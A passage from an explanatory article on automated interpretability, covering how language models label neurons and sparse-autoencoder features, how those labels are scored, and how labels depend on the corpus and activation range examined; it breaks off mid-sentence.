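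The largest gains came from writing many explanations and keeping the best. Five explanations of one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best was a list of word fragments containing "ab" and similar letters, while the worst described "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". With more attempts, the average score of the best one rises quickly, then levels off, following a power law.

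Scoring dozens of explanations for every neuron with a large simulator would be too expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the activations directly. They then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. For the full set of neurons, they took the best of 25 explanations from the trained GPT-4o-mini. The total cost was about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

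For comparison, an expert (one of the researchers) spent six hours explaining 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert could test each draft with the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three drafts per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic explanation was better for 75 of the neurons. In 2023, GPT-4 had done worse than people. But the model had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert had about three, so the scores compare two procedures rather than how well each understands a neuron.

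The 0.61 average isn't directly comparable with the 0.151 of Bills and colleagues, because the explained model, the texts and the simulator all differ. The simulator alone makes a large difference. When Choi and colleagues scored the same explanations with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't been trained as a simulator, the averages fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for the automatic explanations and from 0.55 to 0.34 for the human ones. The automatic explanations still scored higher, which is encouraging, but absolute scores mean little unless we know which simulator produced them. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn to rely on patterns in the wording that a human reader wouldn't understand, and so give higher scores to explanations that are less useful to people.

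The decline with depth didn't fully return either. In Llama, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.

Again, 20 of the 25 scoring excerpts were top-activating ones, and the researchers sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. They mention neurons with explanations about the Bible that were active on text with no biblical content. A better-trained explainer can't do much about this if it has to describe several unrelated things in one sentence. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives a polysemantic neuron several explanations rather than a single vague one. It has a language model propose broad explanations from the top excerpts, breaks them into single ideas and groups these into separate meanings. It then revises the description of each meaning using the neuron's actual activations.

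## How are the features of sparse autoencoders labelled?

Instead of writing several explanations for a polysemantic neuron, researchers can look for units that need only one explanation each. Bills and colleagues had shown that this could work by finding directions in GPT-2 whose explanations scored far higher than those of its neurons, but they had selected the directions for how well an explanation fitted them. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without using explanations, so a good label for one of them is better evidence about the network.

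Bricken and colleagues first tried to get rid of polysemantic neurons by training language models in which only a few neurons, or even just one, could be active at once. The neurons remained polysemantic, because polysemanticity improves a model's predictions. The researchers therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. Its input x is the list of activations in one part of the language model at one token, and it learns to output the same list. In between, it has to express x as a combination of features from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the list has numbers. The *encoder* calculates how active each feature is:

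fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and a learned offset for feature i, b is a learned list of numbers shared by all features, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. The *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds everything up:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few per token. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

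Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the text has three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), academic citations have (0, 1), and HTTP requests have (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, and the second on citations and HTTP requests. If the neurons' activations at some token are (3, 4), the token could be an HTTP request with an activation of 5, or Korean text at 3 together with a citation at 4. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but with α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so training favours the single feature. An encoder can learn to choose it. If the "Korean" feature has the encoder weights 1 and −0.75 and no offset, its activation is 3 on Korean text at (3, 0), and 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0 on the HTTP request at (3, 4).

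In this example, a Korean academic citation could produce exactly the same activations as an HTTP request, and the autoencoder would wrongly register the request. Such coincidences should be rarer with hundreds of neurons, but the method relies on few features being present at once. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. Lowering the HTTP feature from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes newer designs that avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of features per token instead of using a penalty.

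Stronger mathematical methods exist for finding sparse combinations, but Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access.

*Towards Monosemanticity* trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in most detail. When the reconstruction from this dictionary replaced the neurons' activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Even correct labels for every feature would therefore describe only part of what the neurons do.

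### Features compared with neurons and other directions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used almost the same scoring method as Bills and colleagues. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, of a small language model called Pythia-70M. For each feature, they recorded activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 most activating fragments, and it wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other top fragments and five random ones, or 640 tokens in all.

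The first five features in one dictionary give an idea of the results:

| GPT-4's explanation (the fourth shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| instances of the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

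The average is only about 0.31, and the explanation with the highest score lists two unrelated things. A feature can evidently be polysemantic too.

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features with 150 directions of each of four other kinds: single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the features scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage left. The ranking was similar when the researchers scored explanations on random fragments alone, although all scores were lower.

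Single coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions. Bau and colleagues found the opposite when they rotated the units of an image network. The two results are compatible because each neuron has its own ReLU or similar function, which makes training more likely to align concepts with single neurons, while the coordinates of the residual stream have no such function. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to neurons, many features again had better explanations than the neurons did. But many others never fired, and in some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to label.

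Bricken and colleagues used Claude as both explainer and simulator. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons, which agreed with their human ratings. They added a test that doesn't depend on activations. Each feature makes some next tokens more likely, and Claude had to judge from the explanation whether a given token was one of them. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder had learned only from activations, so nothing in its training favoured explanations that also fit the output.

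One feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one responds mostly to letters and another to digits. The researchers understood the third only after decoding its top examples, which turned out to encode ordinary text, unlike those of the other two. An explainer that sees only the undecoded strings would probably write "base64" for all three. Splitting can also follow arbitrary boundaries. In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it appears to cover, with no clear pattern, and more specific features activate instead. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty α and found a smooth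 trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly best value. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary.

### The cost of simulation

With dictionaries this large, simulation became very expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. By 2024 researchers were training dictionaries on much larger models, such as GPT-4 and, in the work of Templeton and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

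Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the simulated numbers with yes-or-no judgements. A feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so most of what there is to predict is whether it fires, not how strongly. We can work out how much is lost. Suppose a feature fires on a share p of tokens, with an average activation of m and a standard deviation of s when it fires. The variance of its activations over all tokens is

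p(1 − p)m² + ps²

A perfect yes-or-no prediction accounts for the first part, which is about m²/(m² + s²) of the total when p is tiny. If s is half of m, this share is 80%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. A simulator that predicts well whether a feature fires could therefore get a high simulation score without predicting any differences in strength.

The savings are considerable. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

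| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Providers of the leading closed models don't release the probabilities needed to simulate all tokens at once. Anyone using these models therefore has to simulate token by token, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

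### Detection and fuzzing

In *detection*, a language model reads an explanation and five short passages, and marks each passage 1 if it fits the explanation or 0 if it doesn't. The model doesn't have to find the words that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues' instructions to the model include an example explanation about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The first passage mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski", so the right answer is 1. Another lists names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, so the right answer is 0.

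In *fuzzing*, markers enclose some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. For the Gronkowski passage with "tight end" marked, the right answer is again 1. For a passage about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked, the right answer is 0, because neither word names a position. A model could reasonably accept the same passage in detection, since it is about football.

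The score is the share of correct answers over equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose there are 100 of each, and the model judges that 80 of the activating passages and 10 of the others fit the explanation. It is right on 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 passages, a score of 0.85. The feature fires on 80 of the 90 passages judged to fit, a precision of 0.89. In ordinary text the precision would be much lower. If the feature fires on one passage in 1,000, then among a million passages the model would accept 800 of the 1,000 activating ones and 99,900 of the rest, a precision of under 1%. A score of 0.85 shows that the explanation is informative, but an alarm that went off whenever a passage fit the explanation would still be useless.

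Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 explanations, and also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted individual passages. The raters used a four-point scale similar to the one that Templeton and colleagues had used on Claude 3 Sonnet, which runs from unrelated to the text to a full description of the active tokens. These are the rank correlations:

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
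|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | | |
| Simulation | 0.44 | 0.75 | |
| Human ratings | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with simulation scores because both depend on finding the right tokens. They also agree best with human judgments, so by this measure fuzzing is no worse than simulation, and it takes less compute. Simulation and detection scores agree rather weakly, given that people use them for the same purpose.

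Two examples show why the scores differ. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the model could confirm that a marked "is" was such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection because nearly every passage contains such a verb and the explanation doesn't specify the context in which the feature fires. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to recognise, but the simulator also had to predict which parts of the address were active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

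They tried two other scores. One measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages, and the other compares an explanation with passages using a small text-matching model. The second costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but both scores agreed much less with human ratings (0.34 and 0.32). Detection and fuzzing have stayed in use longer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses the same detection prompt, though it scores the answers by how well they separate activating from non-activating passages across cut-offs.

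Paulo and colleagues used these scores to repeat the comparison of features with neurons on larger models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations from 40 passages per feature, drawn from the whole range of activations. Neurons are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted a neuron as active at a token only if it was among the 32 most active there. The table gives median scores.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
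|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The explanations for Llama's neurons are barely better than random ones, whereas Choi and colleagues reported high scores for neurons in the chat version of the same model. However, Choi and colleagues kept the best of many explanations and scored them mostly on top-activating excerpts, while Paulo and colleagues tested one explanation over the full range of activations. A neuron may well be easy to describe when it is most active and hard to describe otherwise. The table therefore supports the claim that features are easier to label than neurons, but it doesn't show that neurons have no usable labels.

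Better explainers might not raise the scores much. On 100 features, explanations written by a person had a median of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The person's explanations were clearly better only on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against about 0.30. Some features had low scores because their effect on the model's output is easier to describe than what activates them.

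### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia hosts most of these labels. The site has a page for each feature, which shows its explanations and any scores next to the passages that activate it. Users can search the explanations for a word, and anyone can download the site's data in bulk. Paulo and colleagues released their explanations for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in collaboration with the site. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that a dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which researchers usually inspect about a hundred by hand. They add that Neuronpedia gives users little guidance on which features to check.

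According to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, when someone runs a fuzzing test, the site stores the text, the activations and the model's answers, but not which tokens were marked. A test of a GPT-2 small feature usually uses 20 activating passages of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation is in the middle, and five non-activating passages. Over 1,001 runs on 500 random features, the model's average accuracy was 0.838, with both kinds of passage weighted equally. However, the model can find the right answer without the explanation by using the position of the peak and the marks.

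Many labels have no stored test. Chen found only one autoencoder with fuzzing runs at scale. In another, for the model Gemma 2 2B, only 12 of the first 1,200 features had any. Cost may be one reason. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs about $200 per million features, while testing them by detection would cost almost $6,000 per million even with the cheaper model. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it also predicts activations on unseen examples, both activating and non-activating. By that standard, the evidence for many labels on Neuronpedia is weak.

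A check by hand suggests that the labels can be poor. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random features from one autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top-activating passages had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the label on Neuronpedia was accurate for 23 and wrong for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The sample was small and came from a single layer, so results may differ elsewhere. The features were a larger problem than the labels, since no label could have been right for the 155 unless the passages shared something the researchers missed.

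### Explaining a feature from its direction

All the methods so far write a label from examples. Meng and colleagues instead trained a language model to explain a feature from its decoder direction alone. They start with a fixed prompt that ends in "The target concept is:" and add the direction to the model's internal activations at the last four tokens of the prompt. If h is the activation list at one of these tokens, the new list is

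h′ = h + α n v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the lists at the four tokens, and α is 0.2 (here a measure of strength, not the penalty from before). If n is 50, the addition has length 10. The model then completes the sentence.

Before it was trained for this task, the model gave answers that agreed with the label on Neuronpedia for only 1% to 3% of the features. The researchers therefore trained the layers above the point of injection on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and labels, and left the earlier layers unchanged so that the directions kept their meaning. The labels came from Neuronpedia, after another language model had filtered out those that were vague or didn't match their examples.

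With the largest training set, Gemma 3 27B's label agreed with the existing one for 52.3% of 1,000 new features that met the same quality standard as the training data, and for 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter standard. With only 1,500 training pairs, agreement was 36.4% and 41.3%. Agreement was lower for features from later layers. With 12,000 pairs, it was 48.1% for layer 16 and 24.5% for layer 53 on the first set of features. Smaller models did much worse.

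The trained model also worked on a different autoencoder for the same layer, without further training. To explain features from another model, it needs an adapter, which is a matrix W plus an offset that converts one model's activations into the other's. A feature's direction v is a difference between two activation lists, so the offset cancels and the converted direction is Wv. Meng and colleagues trained adapters on ordinary text, with no labels. For features from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using an adapter was slightly better than training that model to explain its own features (18.2% against 17.6%), but for the 4-billion-parameter model it was worse (32.8% against 37.6%).

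| | Labelling from examples | SAEVerbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first label | A prompt and a ready-made language model | Thousands of good labels, and a round of training |
| For each new autoencoder | Running the language model over a large collection of text | Nothing for the same layer; otherwise an adapter or new training |
| For each feature | Dozens of passages with activations | The decoder direction |

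The new method takes less compute once it is trained, but it depends on the old one. Its training and test labels both came from top-activating examples, so it can learn the typical mistakes in those labels and score well for repeating them. Agreement is also a loose standard, because the judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the original. The tests cover only features that already had a good label, which were a small minority in the researchers' own sample.

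The new label is sometimes better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's label was "forever", the word on which the feature peaks in all its top examples. But the model receives a feature's direction without the encoder's weights and offset, which help determine when the feature fires. Two features with the same direction and different offsets would get the same label, even if one fired on a hundred times as many tokens.

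*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a similar method, uses activation scores as the reward in training. The model can then learn from how the feature responds, rather than only imitating existing labels.

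## How much does a label depend on the examples it was written from?

Anyone who labels a unit from examples has to choose a collection of inputs and a part of the unit's activation range to look at. Even SAEVerbalizer, which works from a feature's direction, was trained on labels written this way. If a different collection or range would have led to a different label, the label reflects the choice at least as much as the unit.

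### One neuron and three corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked in the language model BERT for neurons with a clear meaning. They found many, but the meanings changed when they used different text.

They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a special token at the start, and treated each number as a neuron.

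Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active on those asking what a song means, such as one about Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activate it most describe historical events and begin with a date. In the novels, they describe a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A labeller who saw only one of these corpora would have found the examples consistent and had no reason to doubt the label.

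To find out how common this is, the researchers drew neurons at random and took the ten sentences from a corpus that activated each neuron most. Two annotators looked in each set for a pattern, defined as a property that at least three of the ten sentences share. They also looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for random directions and in sets of ten random sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

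| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, though this average is based on little data. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, but their percentages for the separate corpora imply only 25 sets of sentences in total: 5 from Quora, 8 and 6 from the two Wikipedia corpora, and 6 from the novels. The annotators could therefore have seen at most five neurons on all four corpora.

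The comparison with random directions doesn't depend on that average. Random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten sentences is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Bau and colleagues did find a difference between neurons and random directions in image networks, but they measured the fit over a whole dataset.

The result may not apply to neurons inside a layer. The 768 numbers are coordinates of the list that BERT's layers pass on, and such coordinates also did no better than random directions in tests by Cunningham and colleagues. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at two earlier layers only informally, but believe the illusion occurs there too.

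### Why the patterns change with the corpus

A neuron's activation is only one of the 768 numbers in BERT's representation. A question about a song and a sentence about a battle could both activate neuron 221 at 0.9 but differ so much in the other 767 numbers that their representations have almost nothing in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues name three causes of the illusion, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. The sentences from the four corpora formed separate clusters in BERT's activations, and a simple linear classifier could tell most of the corpora apart with high accuracy. The sentences that activate a neuron most therefore come from a different region of the activation space for each corpus. Many of the patterns that the annotators wrote down could also describe the corpus itself, such as programming and Indian jobs for Quora, census data and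 school districts for Wikipedia, and flirtation and quoted speech for the novels.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If a neuron's top ten sentences come from the same small region, they will share a topic even if the neuron has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each one to its nearest neighbours. The distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern (an average IoU of 0.026) than for those without (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.

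The third cause is the annotators, who sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. In just over half of the sets of random sentences, at least one annotator reported a pattern.

BERT may still have directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Five groups can come in 120 orders, only two of which are steady, so a steady trend would appear by chance 1.7% of the time. In single corpora, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend.

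Only 1.9% of the pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora. If the trends in different corpora were independent, the figure would be about 0.5% (the product of the four rates), so some directions keep their meaning across corpora. The words with the most such trends are mostly very common, such as "can" and "is". These trends span the whole range of activations, and a person who reads the ten sentences with the highest activations is unlikely to notice that "can" is slightly more frequent than usual.

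The top sentences may also be unlike the rest of the dataset. Among the Quora questions, one about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of questions that lie farthest from the others fill 48% of top-ten places. Several neurons would get a label such as "nested quotation marks" because the same few odd questions activate all of them. However, the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of the questions.

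### Would a more diverse corpus help?

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that their work on GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the interpretability illusion.

They study only *next-token neurons*, whose output weights closely match the model's representation of one token, such as "go". Such a neuron should help predict that token in any kind of text. The researchers identify the neuron from the weights alone, so the token they assign can't depend on a corpus. But the token is only what the neuron promotes in the output, and which inputs activate the neuron remains an open question.

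The other reason is that their examples come from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. A pattern that holds across code and novels is better evidence than one found only in text from Quora. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They checked 50 of these sets, and all of them drew on at least two parts of the Pile, with 46 drawing on three or more.

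Mixing corpora doesn't always reveal all the patterns, though. In the BERT data, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of corpora. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Pooling two such corpora would produce a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, so the labeller would never see the pattern from the other. Taking the top examples from each corpus separately avoids this.

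Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text. They didn't label the same neurons on separate corpora and compare the results, so their reply is plausible but not directly tested. The reply also covers only a small group of unusually simple neurons.

### The probing dataset in image networks

Network dissection seems less exposed to this problem, because it measures the fit over a whole dataset and doesn't rely on an annotator's interpretation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a ResNet-18 scene classifier. They labelled the same units twice, once with the 19,733 ADE20k images in Broden and once with its 10,103 Pascal images.

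With both datasets, 123 units passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. The main text gives the number of these that got very different labels as 60, and the appendix gives it as 69. Either way, about half of the labels depended on the choice of images.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
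| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

Concepts missing from Broden could explain some of the disagreements, but not the one over unit 257. ADE20k has a label for buses, which unit 386 received, yet unit 257 was labelled a tent detector on ADE20k and a bus detector on Pascal, where its IoU was unusually high.

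Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity does not explain why these units get different labels from different datasets. If each dataset were bringing out one of a unit's several meanings, the unit should pass the cut-off for both of its concepts, but only 7 of the 69 units did.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the IoU also depends on how common a concept is. If a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers a smaller share q, the overlap can be at most q and the union is at least 0.5%, so

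IoU ≤ q / 0.5%

A concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the pixels to reach the 0.04 cut-off. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but in only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If dogs fill an average of 4% of the images they appear in, they cover 0.02% of ADE20k, and a unit would have to fire on every dog pixel to reach the cut-off. A unit that responds to both dogs and sofas could easily fail the test for "dog" on ADE20k even though it detects dogs.

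The images also differ in ways that the labels don't record. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences when they explained the network's output classes, where the right answer is known. The concepts that best predicted "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

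Starting from a concept and looking for its direction in the network's activations doesn't solve the problem either. For 32 concepts, the researchers used each dataset to learn a direction that separates images with the concept from images without it. The directions worked well on their own datasets, but the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 would mean identical directions).

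Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining the network's last layer on the probing dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions, then checking how often the new predictions match the originals. For a scene classifier, they matched 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier, whose probing and training images came from the same collection, they matched 89.3% of the time. By this measure, neither ADE20k nor Pascal closely resembles the scene classifier's training data, though ADE20k comes closer.

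The advice is a sensible way to avoid absurd labels, such as the "pool table" unit that La Rosa and Gilpin found in a bird classifier. But a unit's label on familiar images may not hold on unfamiliar ones, which probably matter most to someone who wants to use the unit as a monitor. The advice is also hard to follow, because few datasets have the necessary annotations. Generated captions and word lists remove that obstacle, but the labeller still has to run the unit on some collection of images.

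### How little of the range most labellers see

Most methods look only at the top of a unit's range, where the labeller or the search algorithm gets the following material:

| Year | Method | Material for the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Labelling by hand (Zhou and colleagues) | The 60 most activating image regions |
| 2017 | Network dissection | Pixels in the top 0.5% of activations |
| 2020 | Logical formulas | Pixels in the top 0.5% of activations |
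| 2022 | MILAN | The 15 most activating images, with masks at the 99th percentile |
| 2022 | CLIP-Dissect | The 100 most activating images |
| 2023 | GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 | The top 5 of 60,000 excerpts or the top 20 of 50,000 (accounts differ) |
| 2023 | SASC | 30 of the 50 most activating three-word phrases |
| 2023 | Sparse-autoencoder features (Cunningham and colleagues) | 5 of the 20 most activating of 50,000 fragments |
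| 2024 | Describe-and-Dissect | The images and crops with the highest average activation |

Language models labelled units from an even smaller share of the data than pixel counts did. Even by the higher count, GPT-4 received 0.04% of the excerpts, while network dissection used 0.5% of the activations. One practical reason is that a language model can read only a limited number of examples at once. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI researchers also got better explanations when they showed GPT-4 highly activating excerpts than when they showed it random ones. But examples could also come from the wide range of weaker activations that most units have between those two.

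### Labels for five activation ranges

Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method that La Rosa and colleagues published in 2023, extends the search for logical formulas to all of a unit's non-zero activations:

1. Collect the unit's non-zero activations over the whole dataset and divide them into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each value to the nearest of five averages.
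2. For each group, mark the pixels where the activation lies between the group's lowest and highest value.
3. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with these pixels.

A unit gets five labels, one for each range of activations. The researchers preferred clusters to equal slices because a fixed boundary might split the activations that belong to one concept. With 10 or 15 clusters, most of the additional labels were repeats.

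The original beam search would have been too slow to run five times per unit, so La Rosa and colleagues first estimated an upper limit for each formula's score from the sizes and outlines of the concepts in each image. For the top range, this cut the number of exact calculations from almost 40,000 to 129 on average.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using ADE20k. A "default label" is a formula, such as "black OR blue OR grey", that the search also returns for untrained networks.

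| Activation range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0% |

The lowest range has by far the best scores but the least informative labels. Weak activations and common colours both cover large areas of most images, so they overlap a great deal even though they have little to do with each other. La Rosa and colleagues call such ranges unspecialised. In DenseNet-161, where the units they studied can also have negative activations, the middle range was unspecialised in 95% of units and the lowest in only 5%. Whether a range is specialised therefore depends on how close its activations are to zero, and strongly negative activations can have specific labels.

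Ranges 3 and 4 almost never had default labels, so a label based on the top 0.5% leaves out weaker activations that also follow a pattern. Often this pattern is a more general version of the one in the strongest activations. Unit 455 responds to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. The weaker activations also tend to surround the object that causes the strong ones. For units like this, the usual label is too narrow but not misleading.

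Other units respond to unrelated things at different activation levels. Unit 368's labels for different ranges include windmill, closet and amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the top range alone.

This increase could occur even if the lower ranges are no messier, because a unit now counts as having one meaning only if all five labels are related. That is a much stricter test than having a single coherent label. If each range independently had a 31% chance of an incoherent label, 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the units would fail. The other 15%, whose labels are related at every level, may be more informative. Both figures come from the researchers' own judgement, which they describe as subjective.

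The weaker activations clearly matter as a group, so the lower ranges can't be ignored on the grounds that the network doesn't use them. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. It changed in 9.7% of cases for the lowest range and in 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed it in 12.9% of cases. Each weaker activation probably matters much less than each one in the top 0.5%, since a low range contains far more activations.

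Clustering addresses the reliance on the strongest activations but not the dependence on the dataset. The formulas still consist of ADE20k's concepts, and La Rosa and colleagues cite Ramaswamy and colleagues on this point. When La Rosa and colleagues repeated the analysis with Pascal, the results across the five ranges were broadly similar, but they don't claim that individual units would keep their labels.

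### Sampling from the whole range

For a language model, the simplest equivalent is to show the explainer weaker examples alongside the strong ones. Paulo and colleagues did this with sparse-autoencoder features, using 40 passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Such a sample could have shown the explainer that some of Choi and colleagues' "Bible" neurons also fire, more weakly, on text with no biblical content.

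How much a sample reveals depends on how common each pattern is. If a pattern accounts for a share p of the passages on which the unit fires, 40 random ones will all miss it with a probability of

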